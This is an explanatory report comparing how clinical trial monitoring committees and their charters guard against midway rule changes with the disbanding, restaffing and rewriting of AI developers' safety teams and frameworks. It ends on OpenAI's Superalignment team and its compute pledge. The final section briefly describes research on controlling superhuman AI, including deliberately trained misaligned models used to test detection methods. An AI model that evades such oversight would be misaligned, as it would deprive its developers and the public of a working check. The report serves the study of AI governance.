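# Disbanding, restaffing and rewriting the charters of AI developers' internal safety bodies, compared with clinical trial monitoring committees

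## What a trial monitoring charter fixes, and who may change it

Companies that build advanced AI models keep internal groups that test whether a model is dangerous, and some of these groups have a say in whether the company releases it. Several developers also publish policies that set out which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. Between 2023 and late 2026, a number of developers closed such groups, changed their members or leaders, or rewrote the policies, often while still working on the affected models. Some of those changes were probably sensible, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a change was sensible or just convenient for the company, and a check that a company can remove or rewrite at will is weak.

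Clinical trials faced a similar problem decades earlier. A trial of a new heart drug can last for years, and the company behind it has a lot of money at stake. Somebody has to review the results as they come in so that the trial can be stopped if the drug is killing people. But whoever sees those results may also be tempted to change the criteria for success. The usual solution is a data monitoring committee, also called a data and safety monitoring board, whose members are outside the trial team. The committee reviews the accumulating results and advises the sponsor (the company or institution that runs and pays for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop it. A written charter sets the committee's duties, membership, powers and procedures.

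Ideally, the sponsor and the committee settle the charter before anyone sees comparative results and leave it unchanged until the trial ends, and good trials come close to this. Much of this is voluntary, however, and regulators have written far more about when a charter should exist than about how to amend it.

### What the committee does, and why it alone sees the results

In a randomised trial, investigators assign patients by chance to the new treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. If the trial is blinded, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. An interim analysis is done before the trial is complete, and unblinded results show which treatment group is doing better.

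The main American account of how the committees work is *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), advice to sponsors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices. It traces the formal committee to 1967, when outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health recommended one for large heart studies. They reasoned that someone had to watch the data to protect patients, and that the people who designed and ran the trial might not be objective. Government-funded trials were the first to use committees, and drug companies followed much later. Most trials still have no committee. The FDA recommends one for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, and generally thinks one unnecessary for short studies of symptom relief.

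The committee needs unblinded results to judge whether a drug is causing harm. People with diabetes, for example, have more heart attacks than other people, so a doctor in a diabetes drug trial can't tell from a single heart attack whether the drug caused it. Finding out requires counting heart attacks by treatment group and knowing which group received the drug. The committee also needs to see the benefits, since a side effect that would be intolerable in a useless drug may be acceptable in one that saves lives.

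FDA has two reasons for not wanting the sponsor to see the comparative results. The first is that they may leak. If patients or doctors learn that one arm is ahead, they may drop out, recruit differently or treat people differently, and even someone who keeps quiet can give something away by facial expression. The second is that the results may influence the sponsor's own decisions. Long trials often need changes for reasons unrelated to their results, such as a newly published study from another company, a better test or slow recruitment. A sponsor that has not seen the comparative results can make these changes without being suspected of trying to get a more favourable result. Once it has seen them, the same changes look suspect, and the results may in fact have influenced them, even if the sponsor is trying to be honest.

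So the sponsor's ignorance is useful to the sponsor. It buys the freedom to change things.

In FDA's view, however, trial monitoring committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent of the sponsor. The sponsor, or a steering committee that runs the trial on its behalf, generally appoints the members, gives them their task and pays them. What independence they have comes from knowing things the sponsor doesn't and from procedures both sides agreed beforehand.

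### The charter, item by item

Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter and seek the other's agreement. The contents vary from trial to trial, but most charters cover the same topics.

A trial monitoring charter begins with the committee's membership. FDA describes committees of clinicians from the relevant specialty and at least one biostatistician, with as few as three members. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on Data Monitoring Committees* (2005) recommends that the working procedures, its term for what a charter contains, record the members and their qualifications. Recording the names at the start makes later substitutions traceable.

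A quorum is the minimum attendance at which the committee can act. FDA recommends that the committee define it at its first meeting, by discipline as well as by number, so that three cardiologists cannot decide a statistical question without the statistician. Charters commonly require the chair, one clinician and one statistician. Some add that if the members at a thinly attended meeting lean towards a drastic recommendation, the chair must consult the absent members before issuing it.

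Regulators say much less about replacing members. FDA suggests appointing a spare member or two if the trial is long enough that some will probably leave, and notes that sponsors may want a chair who will commit to the whole trial. Charters often add an attendance rule, under which a member who misses two meetings in a row must say whether they want to stay, and one who misses a third is replaced. These provisions deal with members who leave or stop attending, and the 2006 guidance has no rule about a sponsor that wants to dismiss a member who attends regularly and asks awkward questions.

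The charter's strictest rules cover data access. The committee and the statistician who prepares its reports see results by treatment group, and as a rule nobody else does until the trial is over and the sponsor breaks the blind. The open part of each report has pooled figures on recruitment, dropouts and data quality, and the sponsor normally gets it. The closed part compares results between treatment groups. Many committees label the groups A and B in the closed tables and send the key separately, in case a copy is lost.

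Meetings follow the same division. The sponsor and investigators can attend an open session to answer questions and share outside news, then leave. The charter or the trial protocol (the document that sets out the study's design) sets the meeting schedule, which might be once a year or after a certain number of deaths or heart attacks. The committee can call extra meetings if something worrying turns up. The FDA sees many advantages in holding the first meeting before the trial begins, when members can still object to the plan.

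Stopping guidelines set how large a difference between the groups must be at each interim analysis to justify ending the trial early. The sponsor or steering committee usually proposes them, and FDA advises that the monitoring committee review them before they become final. Although they are also called "stopping rules", they do not bind the monitoring committee. If the benefit reaches the stopping threshold but a safety problem is emerging, the committee may recommend continuing the trial, and FDA expects sponsors to let it use its judgement. The committee also needs less evidence to recommend stopping for harm than for benefit. A trend towards harm can be enough, even if an equally strong trend towards benefit would be far too weak to prove that the drug works.

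The committee recommends that the trial continue as planned, continue with changes, suspend recruitment, or stop. FDA advises putting the recommendation and the reasons for it in writing, with only as much interim data as the sponsor needs to decide. A report that says only "The DMC recommends that the study continue as designed" is complete. The sponsor then decides, and EMA says it is "free to neglect (in whole or in part)" what the committee recommends. Some charters provide for a joint meeting, perhaps with an outside chair, if the two sides disagree.

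A monitoring committee's duty generally lasts until the planned completion of follow-up, which is set by the trial's design. This may be long after the last patient finishes treatment, because deaths and other serious outcomes can take time to appear. FDA's 2006 guidance has no procedure for a sponsor to dissolve a committee midway and continue the trial without one, but it doesn't expressly prohibit this either.

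### Law, guidance and custom

US law requires very little of this. Regulations require a data monitoring committee only for emergency research in which investigators may enrol patients without their consent, for instance because the patients are unconscious. Other regulations are indirectly relevant because they require sponsors to monitor their trials, report serious unexpected reactions to FDA, and deal with FDA and the local ethics boards when they change a protocol. Running an ordinary drug trial without a committee or charter does not in itself break any of these rules.

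Most of the rest is guidance, and in FDA's documents "should" means that something is recommended but not required. FDA still lists the 2006 text as the final version. Its intended successor, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is a draft with firmer wording, and FDA's web page for it says it is neither final nor in effect. Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells services to trial sponsors, still called it a draft on 31 July 2026. People in the industry are preparing for the draft even though nobody has to follow it.

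Europe is in a similar position. EMA's guideline took effect in January 2006, and the agency has since added questions and answers, *Data Monitoring Committees issues*, partly to clarify who is responsible for carrying out a committee's decisions. According to Teerenstra (2025), a statistician who worked on these answers, the agency adopted them in September 2020 and plans to revise the guideline itself. Two guidelines from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, underlie both. ICH E9 covers trial statistics. ICH E6, now in its third revision, covers good clinical practice, and under it a committee should have written operating procedures and keep records of its meetings.

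Much is left to custom. Bierer, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Responsibilities of Data Monitoring Committees*, observed that few guidance documents cover the mechanics of setting up, serving on or reporting to a committee. The attendance rule, the typical quorum and the joint meeting after a disagreement come from templates and habit. Public funders are a partial exception. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Veterans Affairs have required committees in some trials they pay for, and a researcher who wants the grant has to comply.

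Sponsors could mostly ignore these rules, and the best explanation for why they don't is that they want the regulator to approve their drug. FDA may ask to see the charter before the first interim analysis and may ask for the meeting records once the study is complete. EMA expects the application to sell the drug to include the committee's working procedures and all its reports, from both open and closed sessions. A sponsor that tampers with its committee may break no law and still end up, after years of work and great expense, with a trial the agency doesn't believe. That is a strong incentive to follow the rules, though sponsors have still broken or changed them midway in a few well-known trials.

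### When the charter must be final

The documents largely agree on timing. Under FDA's 2006 guidance, the description of the interim analyses and their statistical method should be complete before any unblinded interim analysis. FDA may ask for the charter "well in advance" of that point, ideally before the trial starts. Under FDA's stricter 2024 draft, the charter and every committee member's documented agreement should be in place before any interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. EMA's deadline is earlier. The operating procedures should be in place at the start of the trial, and the committee should be "fully functional" before enrolment begins, so that it can respond to the first sign of danger.

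A committee has to exist before enrolment to protect patients, and its rules have to be set before the first unblinded look at the data to protect the result. If members sign the charter after the trial has started but before anyone has compared the groups, it is late by the European standard, but the delay does not undermine the trial's statistical validity.

FDA's 2006 guidance sets out no procedure for amending a charter and specifies no notice period, required signatures or protected clauses. EMA's list of what the working procedures should document doesn't mention amendments either. Since two parties must agree a charter, the natural reading is that both must agree to any change. Many charters include a clause requiring this, but that too is custom. FDA also accepts that some things will change, such as the layout of the committee's reports, which may well improve once members have used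 it a few times.

The firmest protection comes from the study protocol. If the committee's work could end the trial early or change its size, EMA wants the protocol, as well as the working procedures, to specify the circumstances. American protocols usually also describe the schedule of interim analyses and the statistical approach. Protocols have a formal amendment process that involves regulators and ethics boards. If a sponsor and a committee quietly agreed to loosen the stopping guidelines, their charter would therefore contradict the protocol, and they would need to take the protocol change through outside review. Under ICH E9, a sponsor adding an unplanned interim analysis should complete a protocol amendment describing it before anyone gains access to the unblinded comparison.

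### Why the timing matters: five looks at the data

Suppose a sponsor will call a new drug effective if the difference between the groups reaches p < 0.05. If the drug does nothing, chance alone will produce such a difference in 5% of trials, as long as the sponsor tests only once, at the end.

Suppose somebody tests a useless drug after each fifth of the data comes in, and stops the trial the first time p falls below 0.05. If each test used separate data, the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true figure is lower because each test includes all the data from the earlier ones.

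To calculate the false positive rate, let Z₁ to Z₅ be the standardised difference between the groups at each look. If the drug does nothing, each Z follows a standard normal distribution, and the correlation between Zⱼ and a later Zₖ is √(j/k). The probability that at least one of the five lies outside ±1.96 is about 14%, nearly three times the 5% the sponsor would be claiming.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look. Two classic schemes do this and hold the false positive rate for the whole trial at 5%. Pocock's scheme uses the same strict threshold every time, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with an extremely strict threshold and ends close to the ordinary 5%.

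| Look | False positives so far, testing at p < 0.05 each time | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

A sponsor could defend either scheme. If the charter specifies O'Brien–Fleming and the second look gives p = 0.01, the trial should continue, because 0.01 is well above the threshold of 0.001. But if the sponsor learns the result and persuades the committee to switch to Pocock, the trial can stop immediately and the sponsor can declare success, because 0.01 is below 0.016. Although every threshold in the amended charter comes from a valid published method, the 5% guarantee no longer holds, because the sponsor is in effect stopping when either scheme's threshold is met. A useless drug will meet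 at least one of them more than 5% of the time (though not more than 10%, the sum of the two error rates).

That is the mild case, because only two rules are possible and both are known. In a real trial, nobody can list all the rules the sponsor might have adopted if the data had come out differently, so nobody can work out the error rate. FDA says that protocol changes by a sponsor that knows the interim data may introduce biases that "can be neither quantified nor corrected".

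If the sponsor had made the same switch before the first look at the data, it would have done no harm. The choice could not have depended on the results, so the 5% false-positive rate would still hold. Even a switch halfway through can be safe if the people making it have not seen how the groups compare and the statisticians account for the looks already taken.

The arithmetic applies to claims of benefit. Stopping a trial because the drug looks unlikely to work cannot produce a false claim that it works, and most people would accept some false alarms when stopping for harm. The case for keeping the rule fixed is therefore strongest where the sponsor stands to gain from changing it.

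### Blind and informed amendments

Trials allow changes while they are under way, but whether a change is acceptable depends on whether the people proposing it know which way it would push the result.

FDA therefore recommends that changes to the endpoint (the outcome the trial measures), the size of the trial or the subgroups for analysis come from trial leaders who have no access to the interim comparison. The committee, which does have access, should generally not be involved. In the 2024 draft, FDA explicitly says that a committee should have no part in redesigning a trial after reviewing unblinded data. Some modern trials do adapt to their own results, for example by dropping a dose that isn't working. In those trials, the sponsor plans the adaptations in advance, and the committee's job is to apply that plan, not to propose other changes.

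FDA's own staff also generally remain blinded when they consider a request to amend a protocol. If the sponsor has already seen interim data and bases its request on them, FDA will typically ask for the same data. This seems a good practice because the reviewer then knows as much as the sponsor, though it doesn't undo the harm of the sponsor having seen the data.

Changes made in light of unblinded results are acceptable when they protect participants, although they are suspect when they make success easier to claim. A committee that sees harm in the results may recommend excluding the patients most at risk, lowering the dose, adding a screening test or warning the participants. Nobody wants to forbid these changes, even if they damage the statistics, because the alternative is to go on hurting people.

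In practice, blinding is a matter of degree. Even pooled figures can suggest whether a treatment works. If doctors expect 10% of untreated patients to die and only 6% of all patients in the trial have died, one can guess that the drug is working. FDA would limit even pooled outcome data to those who need them to run the trial. In an open-label trial, where doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment, FDA suggests a "firewall" between the staff who handle individual cases and those who might propose changes. Sponsors sometimes want to see results early for business reasons, such as deciding whether to build a factory. FDA advises against this, but a sponsor does not need its permission. If the sponsor insists, FDA suggests that it send the committee written yes-or-no questions, and that anyone who learns the answers stay out of running the trial afterwards.

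All of this concerns protocols, but it is fairly safe to infer that it applies to charters too, because FDA says it wants both for the same reason, to document that the procedures came before the results. An amendment to the quorum probably doesn't matter much to the statistics, whoever makes it, but an amendment to the stopping guidelines or to the list of people who may see the closed report matters a great deal. The first thing to ask about such an amendment is what trial results the people who wrote it had seen.

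### The AI counterparts

AI developers have several arrangements that people loosely call "safety", and they differ in how much they resemble a monitoring committee.

A safety team is a group of staff who do safety research or testing but have no formal say over release. One example was OpenAI's Superalignment team, which researched how to control future systems much more capable than people. Such a team only slightly resembles a monitoring committee and is closer to the scientists in a drug company who study side effects. Closing it may deprive the company of knowledge it badly needs, but does not remove a veto over release.

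A review body judges whether the company may develop a model further or release it. Some sit inside management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, reviews test results and safeguards and advises the executives. It works much like a monitoring committee, which also reads results and makes recommendations that others may reject. But its position inside the company is more like that of the internal monitoring groups that drug companies set up for less serious trials. FDA thinks such groups may be satisfactory for most of those trials, but it recommends outsiders for trials where people may die.

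Other review bodies are committees of the board. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board oversees safety and can halt a release. It is further removed from the people who build the models, much as a monitoring committee is separate from the trial team. On paper it has more power than a monitoring committee, which can only recommend that a trial stop.

A safety framework is the developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and who decides. It serves as both the charter and the stopping guidelines. It relies mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. As with a stopping boundary, the company sets a threshold before it knows which side of it the measurement will fall on.

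The comparison has limits. Capability thresholds are not based on a 5% error rate, so the calculation with five looks does not apply to them. The logic still applies, because a score on the safe side of a threshold means very little if the people who set the threshold already knew the score. Blinding is also mostly absent. The staff who test a model, the managers who want to ship it and the executives who can amend the framework may all see the same scores in the same week, so a developer would need to make a deliberate effort to have the framework amended by people who don't know the results. Unlike a trial, which ends, a framework covers one model after another. Even a revision made before the next model is tested comes after the last model's tests, and those results are usually a good guide to the next model's.

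### Three kinds of change

Disbandment means that a body stops existing as a unit, whether or not its work continues elsewhere. A company that moves each member of a safety team to a different product group has disbanded the team, even if every project continues.

Reconstitution is a change in a body's members, leader or place in the organisation while the body continues. It ranges from filling a vacancy to replacing every member, which leaves little of the original committee except its name and rules. In clinical trials, examples would be dismissing a committee's statistician or replacing its chair. Regulators have written least about this kind of change.

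A charter change is a change to the written rules, powers or thresholds under which a body works. For AI developers, this mostly means new versions of the safety framework, but it also includes reducing a committee's role from approving releases to only advising on them.

The categories overlap in practice. In one announcement, a company may move a team to a new department, give it a new leader and narrow its remit, which is both a reconstitution and a charter change. If the company then stops filling vacancies until nobody is left, it has disbanded the team without announcing it, and the disbandment may be impossible to date.

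## Trials in which the rules or the committee changed midway

Sponsors have broken or tried to change trial rules midway, even when a regulator would judge the results. In LIGHT, a trial of an obesity drug, the company published an interim result it had agreed to keep secret. In ENHANCE, a trial of a cholesterol drug, the companies announced a new measure of success after the last patient had finished. In BRAIN, a trial of a drug for head injuries, the sponsor got a court order that stopped the monitoring committee from recommending an end to the trial.

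### LIGHT: a company publishes a secret result

Naltrexone-bupropion, sold as Contrave, is a weight-loss pill from the Californian company Orexigen Therapeutics. The FDA initially rejected it because it slightly raised blood pressure and heart rate, and two earlier obesity drugs had left the market after harming patients' hearts. The agency asked for a large trial that counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) reports that investigators at 266 American centres assigned 8,910 patients to the drug or a placebo.

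FDA offered Orexigen a compromise. The trial would run until 378 patients had had one of these events, which would take years, but the company could apply for approval after about a quarter of them. At that point it had to show that the drug did not double the risk, meaning that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was below 2.0. The trial would then continue, possibly with the drug already on sale, and at the end Orexigen had to rule out a ratio of 1.4.

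Orexigen, the data monitoring committee and the academics on the trial's steering committee agreed on a data access plan to keep the early result from the people running the trial. A small team at Orexigen would receive the 25% result, file the application and have nothing more to do with the trial. Everyone else, including the company's business leaders, would stay blinded until the trial ended. The FDA also agreed to keep the result confidential.

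The monitoring committee handed over the data in November 2013. There had been 35 events on the drug and 59 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.59, which easily met the test. FDA approved Contrave on 10 September 2014, but said publicly that far more people inside and outside the company had learned the result than the application required. Because of this breach, FDA ruled that Orexigen could not use LIGHT to meet the 1.4 requirement and would have to run a second trial. FDA still encouraged the company to finish LIGHT.

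On 3 March 2015 the US patent office granted Orexigen a patent on using the drug to reduce cardiovascular risk. The patent contained the 25% result, and the company announced it in a stock market filing the same day. Orexigen's shares rose 32%, according to BioCentury's *Release of Contrave data validates FDA's demand for second trial* (2015). The trial's lead investigator, Steven Nissen of the Cleveland Clinic, said that the plan had "strictly forbidden" the release and that neither the monitoring committee nor the steering committee had approved it. John Jenkins, the head of FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the apparent benefit "likely false". BioPharma Dive reported that he also raised the possibility of fines and of proceedings to withdraw the drug.

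By coincidence, the analysis at 50% of planned events was completed on the day of the announcement. Most of the benefit had gone.

| Share of planned events | Total events, drug / placebo | New events since the last count, drug / placebo | Hazard ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35 / 59 | 35 / 59 | 0.59 (95%: 0.39–0.90) |
| 50% | 90 / 102 | 55 / 43 | 0.88 (99.7%: 0.57–1.34) |
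| 64% (end of trial) | 119 / 124 | 29 / 22 | 0.95 (99.7%: 0.65–1.38) |

After the first quarter, patients on the drug had more events than patients on placebo. This does not prove harm, since the later confidence intervals comfortably include 1.0, but it does show that the early figure was weak evidence of benefit. The early figure's confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.013, which would usually count as statistically significant. However, the plan allowed tests for benefit at 50% and 75%, with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, but none at 25%. Extending the same formula back to 25% would have required a p-value below about 0.00002.

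The steering committee recommended ending the trial on 12 May 2015, and Orexigen and Takeda, the larger company that had taken over as sponsor, agreed. Nissen told TCTMD, in *Controversial LIGHT Trial Now Published but Fails to Illuminate CV Risks*, that the committee had not wanted to stop but felt it had no choice. The committee also published figures from the 50% analysis to correct the impression that the drug protected the heart. Orexigen's shares fell 25% the next day and investors sued, according to the law firm Goodwin.

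Nissen chaired the steering committee and is the lead author of the 2016 paper, so the paper partly defends his own decision, though the event counts support him. The worst consequence was that LIGHT, in which nearly 9,000 people had taken part, could no longer answer its main question about the drug's safety. It could rule out a doubling of risk but not an increase of 40%, and Nissen and colleagues estimated that a new trial would take at least three to four years.

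In the LIGHT trial, Orexigen ignored the rules without anyone amending them, and the monitoring committee had no way to get the data back once it had handed them over. The case is therefore good evidence of how easily a sponsor can bypass a charter without changing it, but it is little evidence of how hard a charter is to change.

### ENHANCE: a new endpoint after the last patient had finished

The ENHANCE dispute was about the trial protocol, not a monitoring committee or its charter. It is still a useful test because the sponsor openly tried to change the definition of success 19 months after the last patient finished.

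Merck and Schering-Plough jointly sold the cholesterol-lowering drug ezetimibe, both alone and in a pill that combined it with an older drug, simvastatin. The ENHANCE trial compared the combination with simvastatin alone in 720 patients with an inherited form of very high cholesterol. Technicians used ultrasound to measure the wall thickness of the carotid arteries, in the neck, at three sites on each side. The primary endpoint was the change in the average of these six measurements over two years.

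*Is ezetimibe/simvastatin no better than simvastatin alone?*, published in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* in July 2008, gives a detailed account. Its author discloses at length having been a paid consultant to the companies. Five readers started on almost 30,000 scans only after the last patient finished in April 2006. Many of the scans were of poor quality. Two of the three sites on each side are hard to see on ultrasound, and the readers discarded 17% of the measurements there.

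On 16 November 2007 the companies convened an expert panel, which reviewed the blinded data and suggested using only measurements from the common carotid artery, the easiest site to measure. Technicians had obtained 97% of the measurements there, compared with 88% across all six sites, and recent trials suggested that this site better predicted patients' health. On 19 November the companies announced that they would follow this advice "to expedite the reporting of the study findings", according to PharmaTimes' *Merck/Schering-Plough backpedals on Vytorin trial endpoint*.

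These are decent scientific reasons, but many people didn't believe them, because the results were already very late and the companies were selling a lot of the drug in the meantime. The Senate Finance Committee's *Senator Grassley asks Merck, Schering-Plough additional questions about Vytorin Study* (2008) includes emails showing that the trial's lead researcher, John Kastelein, had already protested in July 2007 about delays and about plans to analyse additional measurements. He warned Schering-Plough that "you will be seen as a company that tries to hide something". He also seems to have had little say over the endpoint. He told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Health Care Renewal's *Manipulation of ENHANCE Reversed* (2007), that he regretted not standing up to the companies when they first told him of the change.

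Some of the companies' advisers objected at a meeting on 30 November. In December, committees in both houses of Congress began asking about the delay. On 11 December the companies announced that they would keep the original endpoint, and they unblinded the data on 31 December.

The combination pill had shown no benefit. On the original endpoint, artery walls thickened by 0.0111 mm with the combination and by 0.0058 mm with simvastatin alone, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The proposed endpoint would not have shown a benefit either, since the common carotid wall thickened by 0.0019 mm with the combination and by 0.0024 mm with simvastatin alone (p = 0.93). But it would have turned a result slightly against the drug into one very slightly in its favour, which might have allowed a more positive press release.

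The companies said that no one there had known this in November, and nothing in the published record contradicts them. Senator Charles Grassley argued that anyone with the blinded data could have run simulations and learned that the two treatments performed alike. He was only partly right, because a small difference between two groups can't be seen in pooled data. But across all the patients, artery walls had thickened by less than a hundredth of a millimetre on average. Anyone who saw that figure could have guessed that there was almost no thickening for the drug to prevent, and so little chance of showing a benefit.

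On paper, the companies met the usual standard for a midway change, since the people who proposed it had not seen a comparison between the groups. They still had to back down, because outsiders could not check what the companies knew and, after the long delay, had little reason to trust them.

### BRAIN: a court order against the monitoring committee

A sponsor came closest to disabling a monitoring committee in the BRAIN trial. *The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009) describes a study of Anatibant, a drug meant to reduce brain swelling after a head injury. Xytis, a Swiss drug company, sponsored the trial, and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine ran it. The plan was to enrol 400 patients, starting in March 2007.

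The monitoring committee had no formal stopping guidelines because nobody could list in advance all the ways the drug might do harm. It was instructed to use its judgement, and to show unblinded results to the trial's steering committee if the treatment seemed harmful on balance. On 1 November 2007, after reviewing data on 140 patients, it disclosed some results to the steering committee because it was worried about safety. The steering committee suspended recruitment, which had reached 228 patients, so that the monitoring committee could review the data on all of them.

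That review did not take place for seven months. Xytis and the School were already in a legal dispute, and in December 2007 Xytis obtained an injunction from the High Court in London that prohibited both committees from deciding or recommending that the trial should end. Xytis also got the randomisation code, which shows who received the drug, from the company that packed the medicines, and ran three unblinded analyses of its own. The court lifted the injunction in March 2008 and dismissed all claims against the School. When the monitoring committee saw the full data on 6 June, it recommended allowing recruitment to restart. But Xytis withdrew its funding, and the trial ended.

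The figures turned out to be ambiguous. Serious adverse events affected 26.4% of patients on the drug and 19.3% on placebo, but there were so few patients that the drug could have done anything from modestly reducing the risk to more than doubling it. Shakur and colleagues say they do not know whether the company's unblinded analyses influenced its decision to stop paying. Several of them worked for the School that Xytis had taken to court, so they are hardly neutral. People on the company's side disputed parts of their account, though apparently not the injunction.

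The injunction probably didn't expose anyone new to the drug, because no patients joined the trial while it was in force. If recruitment had still been open, the committee could have seen patients dying and been legally unable to advise stopping, whatever its charter said, at least until another hearing.

### Dissolved committees and amended protocols

The BRAIN committee stayed in place, with the same job as before. Well-documented cases of a sponsor dissolving or replacing a monitoring committee midway, or of its members resigning together, are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that sponsors leave committees alone, because charters and minutes are normally confidential during a trial. If the drug fails, the sponsor may never apply to sell it and so may never have to show them to a regulator. If a sponsor replaced awkward committee members in a trial that was later abandoned, the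 public would probably never hear of it.

Sponsors also have less reason to dissolve a committee because they can reject its recommendation or stop funding the trial as Xytis did. Either option would achieve more than dismissing the members and would attract less attention.

Changes to protocols, by contrast, are routine and easy to count. Researchers at the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, which surveys drug companies, reported in 2016 that 57% of protocols had at least one substantial amendment. In their 2024 update the figure was 76%, and the average number of amendments per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3. Comparable figures for charters do not seem to exist.

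Most sponsors change a trial's rules in some way. The Tufts totals include amendments to who can enrol or how often patients visit the clinic, as well as new primary endpoints, which are a very different kind of change. Unlike Orexigen's behaviour, a protocol amendment leaves a dated document that ethics boards and regulators can compare with what the sponsor knew at the time.

### What enforces the rules

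The trial standard is much better at ensuring that a breach has consequences than at preventing one. Orexigen spread its interim result despite a written plan, Merck and Schering-Plough could announce a new endpoint without their lead researcher's support, and Xytis obtained the randomisation code from a contractor.

Ethics boards hardly feature in the published accounts of these disputes, perhaps partly because they review what a sponsor submits, and a company can leak data or go to court without submitting anything. Journals have more influence, mostly at the end of a trial. Since 2005 the leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial publicly before enrolling patients, which makes a switched endpoint easier to spot. Independent authorship also helps. In LIGHT, the sponsors could comment on the paper, but the academic authors made the final decision on its contents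 and reported the unfavorable later results alongside the early one.

Senior researchers can also refuse to continue, as the LIGHT steering committee did, but enforcing a rule this way destroys the trial. In ENHANCE, pressure from advisers, reporters and Congress worked within about three weeks, though it would be unwise to count on such pressure for a less famous drug.

The strongest sanction is the regulator's refusal to accept evidence from a compromised trial. FDA declined to count LIGHT towards the safety requirement, which left Orexigen facing the cost of another trial. FDA did not need to prove that the leak had biased the results or that anyone at the company had meant harm. Even so, it approved the drug while publicly complaining about the breach, so Orexigen got the approval it most wanted on time.

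Joshua Sharfstein and Bruce Psaty proposed a harsher response in an editorial accompanying the 2016 paper. They warned that repeated breaches might leave FDA no choice but to require full safety studies before approval, according to AJMC's *Results and Lessons From the Abandoned LIGHT Study*. They called early approval on interim data "a carefully drawn compromise, not an entitlement." That requirement would hurt every company with a similar drug, which gives the industry some reason to disapprove of firms that leak interim results.

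All of this depends on the sponsor wanting something from the regulator. Once Xytis had stopped paying for the BRAIN trial, threatening to reject the trial's evidence was useless.

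## OpenAI's Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams with safety or policy duties. Superalignment researched how to control future AI systems. AGI Readiness advised the executives and the board on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public. OpenAI needed no outside approval to close them, whereas a drug company that interferes with its own trial still has to persuade a regulator to believe the result.

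None of the three teams could delay or block a model's release, so closing them differed from dissolving a clinical trial monitoring committee. Superalignment's closure still merits a detailed account because OpenAI had publicly promised resources for the team's work.

### Superalignment and the promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. The company thought superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. It admitted it had no way of controlling such a system. Developers mostly train models to behave by having people judge their answers, which stops working once the answers are too difficult for people to judge.

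The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research (the study of how to make AI do what people intend) as a human researcher, then use huge amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of that research. To do this, the team would train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model's network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them.

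Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Their four-year deadline for solving the problem would have fallen in July 2027. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of the company's existing alignment team had joined the new one. Other people remained responsible for making ChatGPT and other current products safe.

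OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" to this problem "over the next four years". Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips, and is an AI company's main expense. Leike wrote at the time that 20% was "not a small amount".

But OpenAI pledged the compute to the problem, not to the team, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. The words "to date" also tied the amount to the compute the company had in July 2023. If its total compute later grew fivefold, the pledged 20% would be only 4% of the new total.

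It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the compute over four years. Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told its members and gave three possible interpretations. The table shows what each would have required, as a percentage of one year's use of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

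| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Most of it in the last year | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 |

The most generous interpretation would have required OpenAI to provide four times as much compute as either of the others. The company could have given the team 1% in its first year and claimed to be on schedule under the least generous one. A trial monitoring committee could not apply a charter that set its stopping threshold somewhere between 1% and 20%.

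### Refused requests for chips

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. Superalignment got a regular share of the compute budgets that OpenAI set every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for extra "flex" compute, but management routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

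In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

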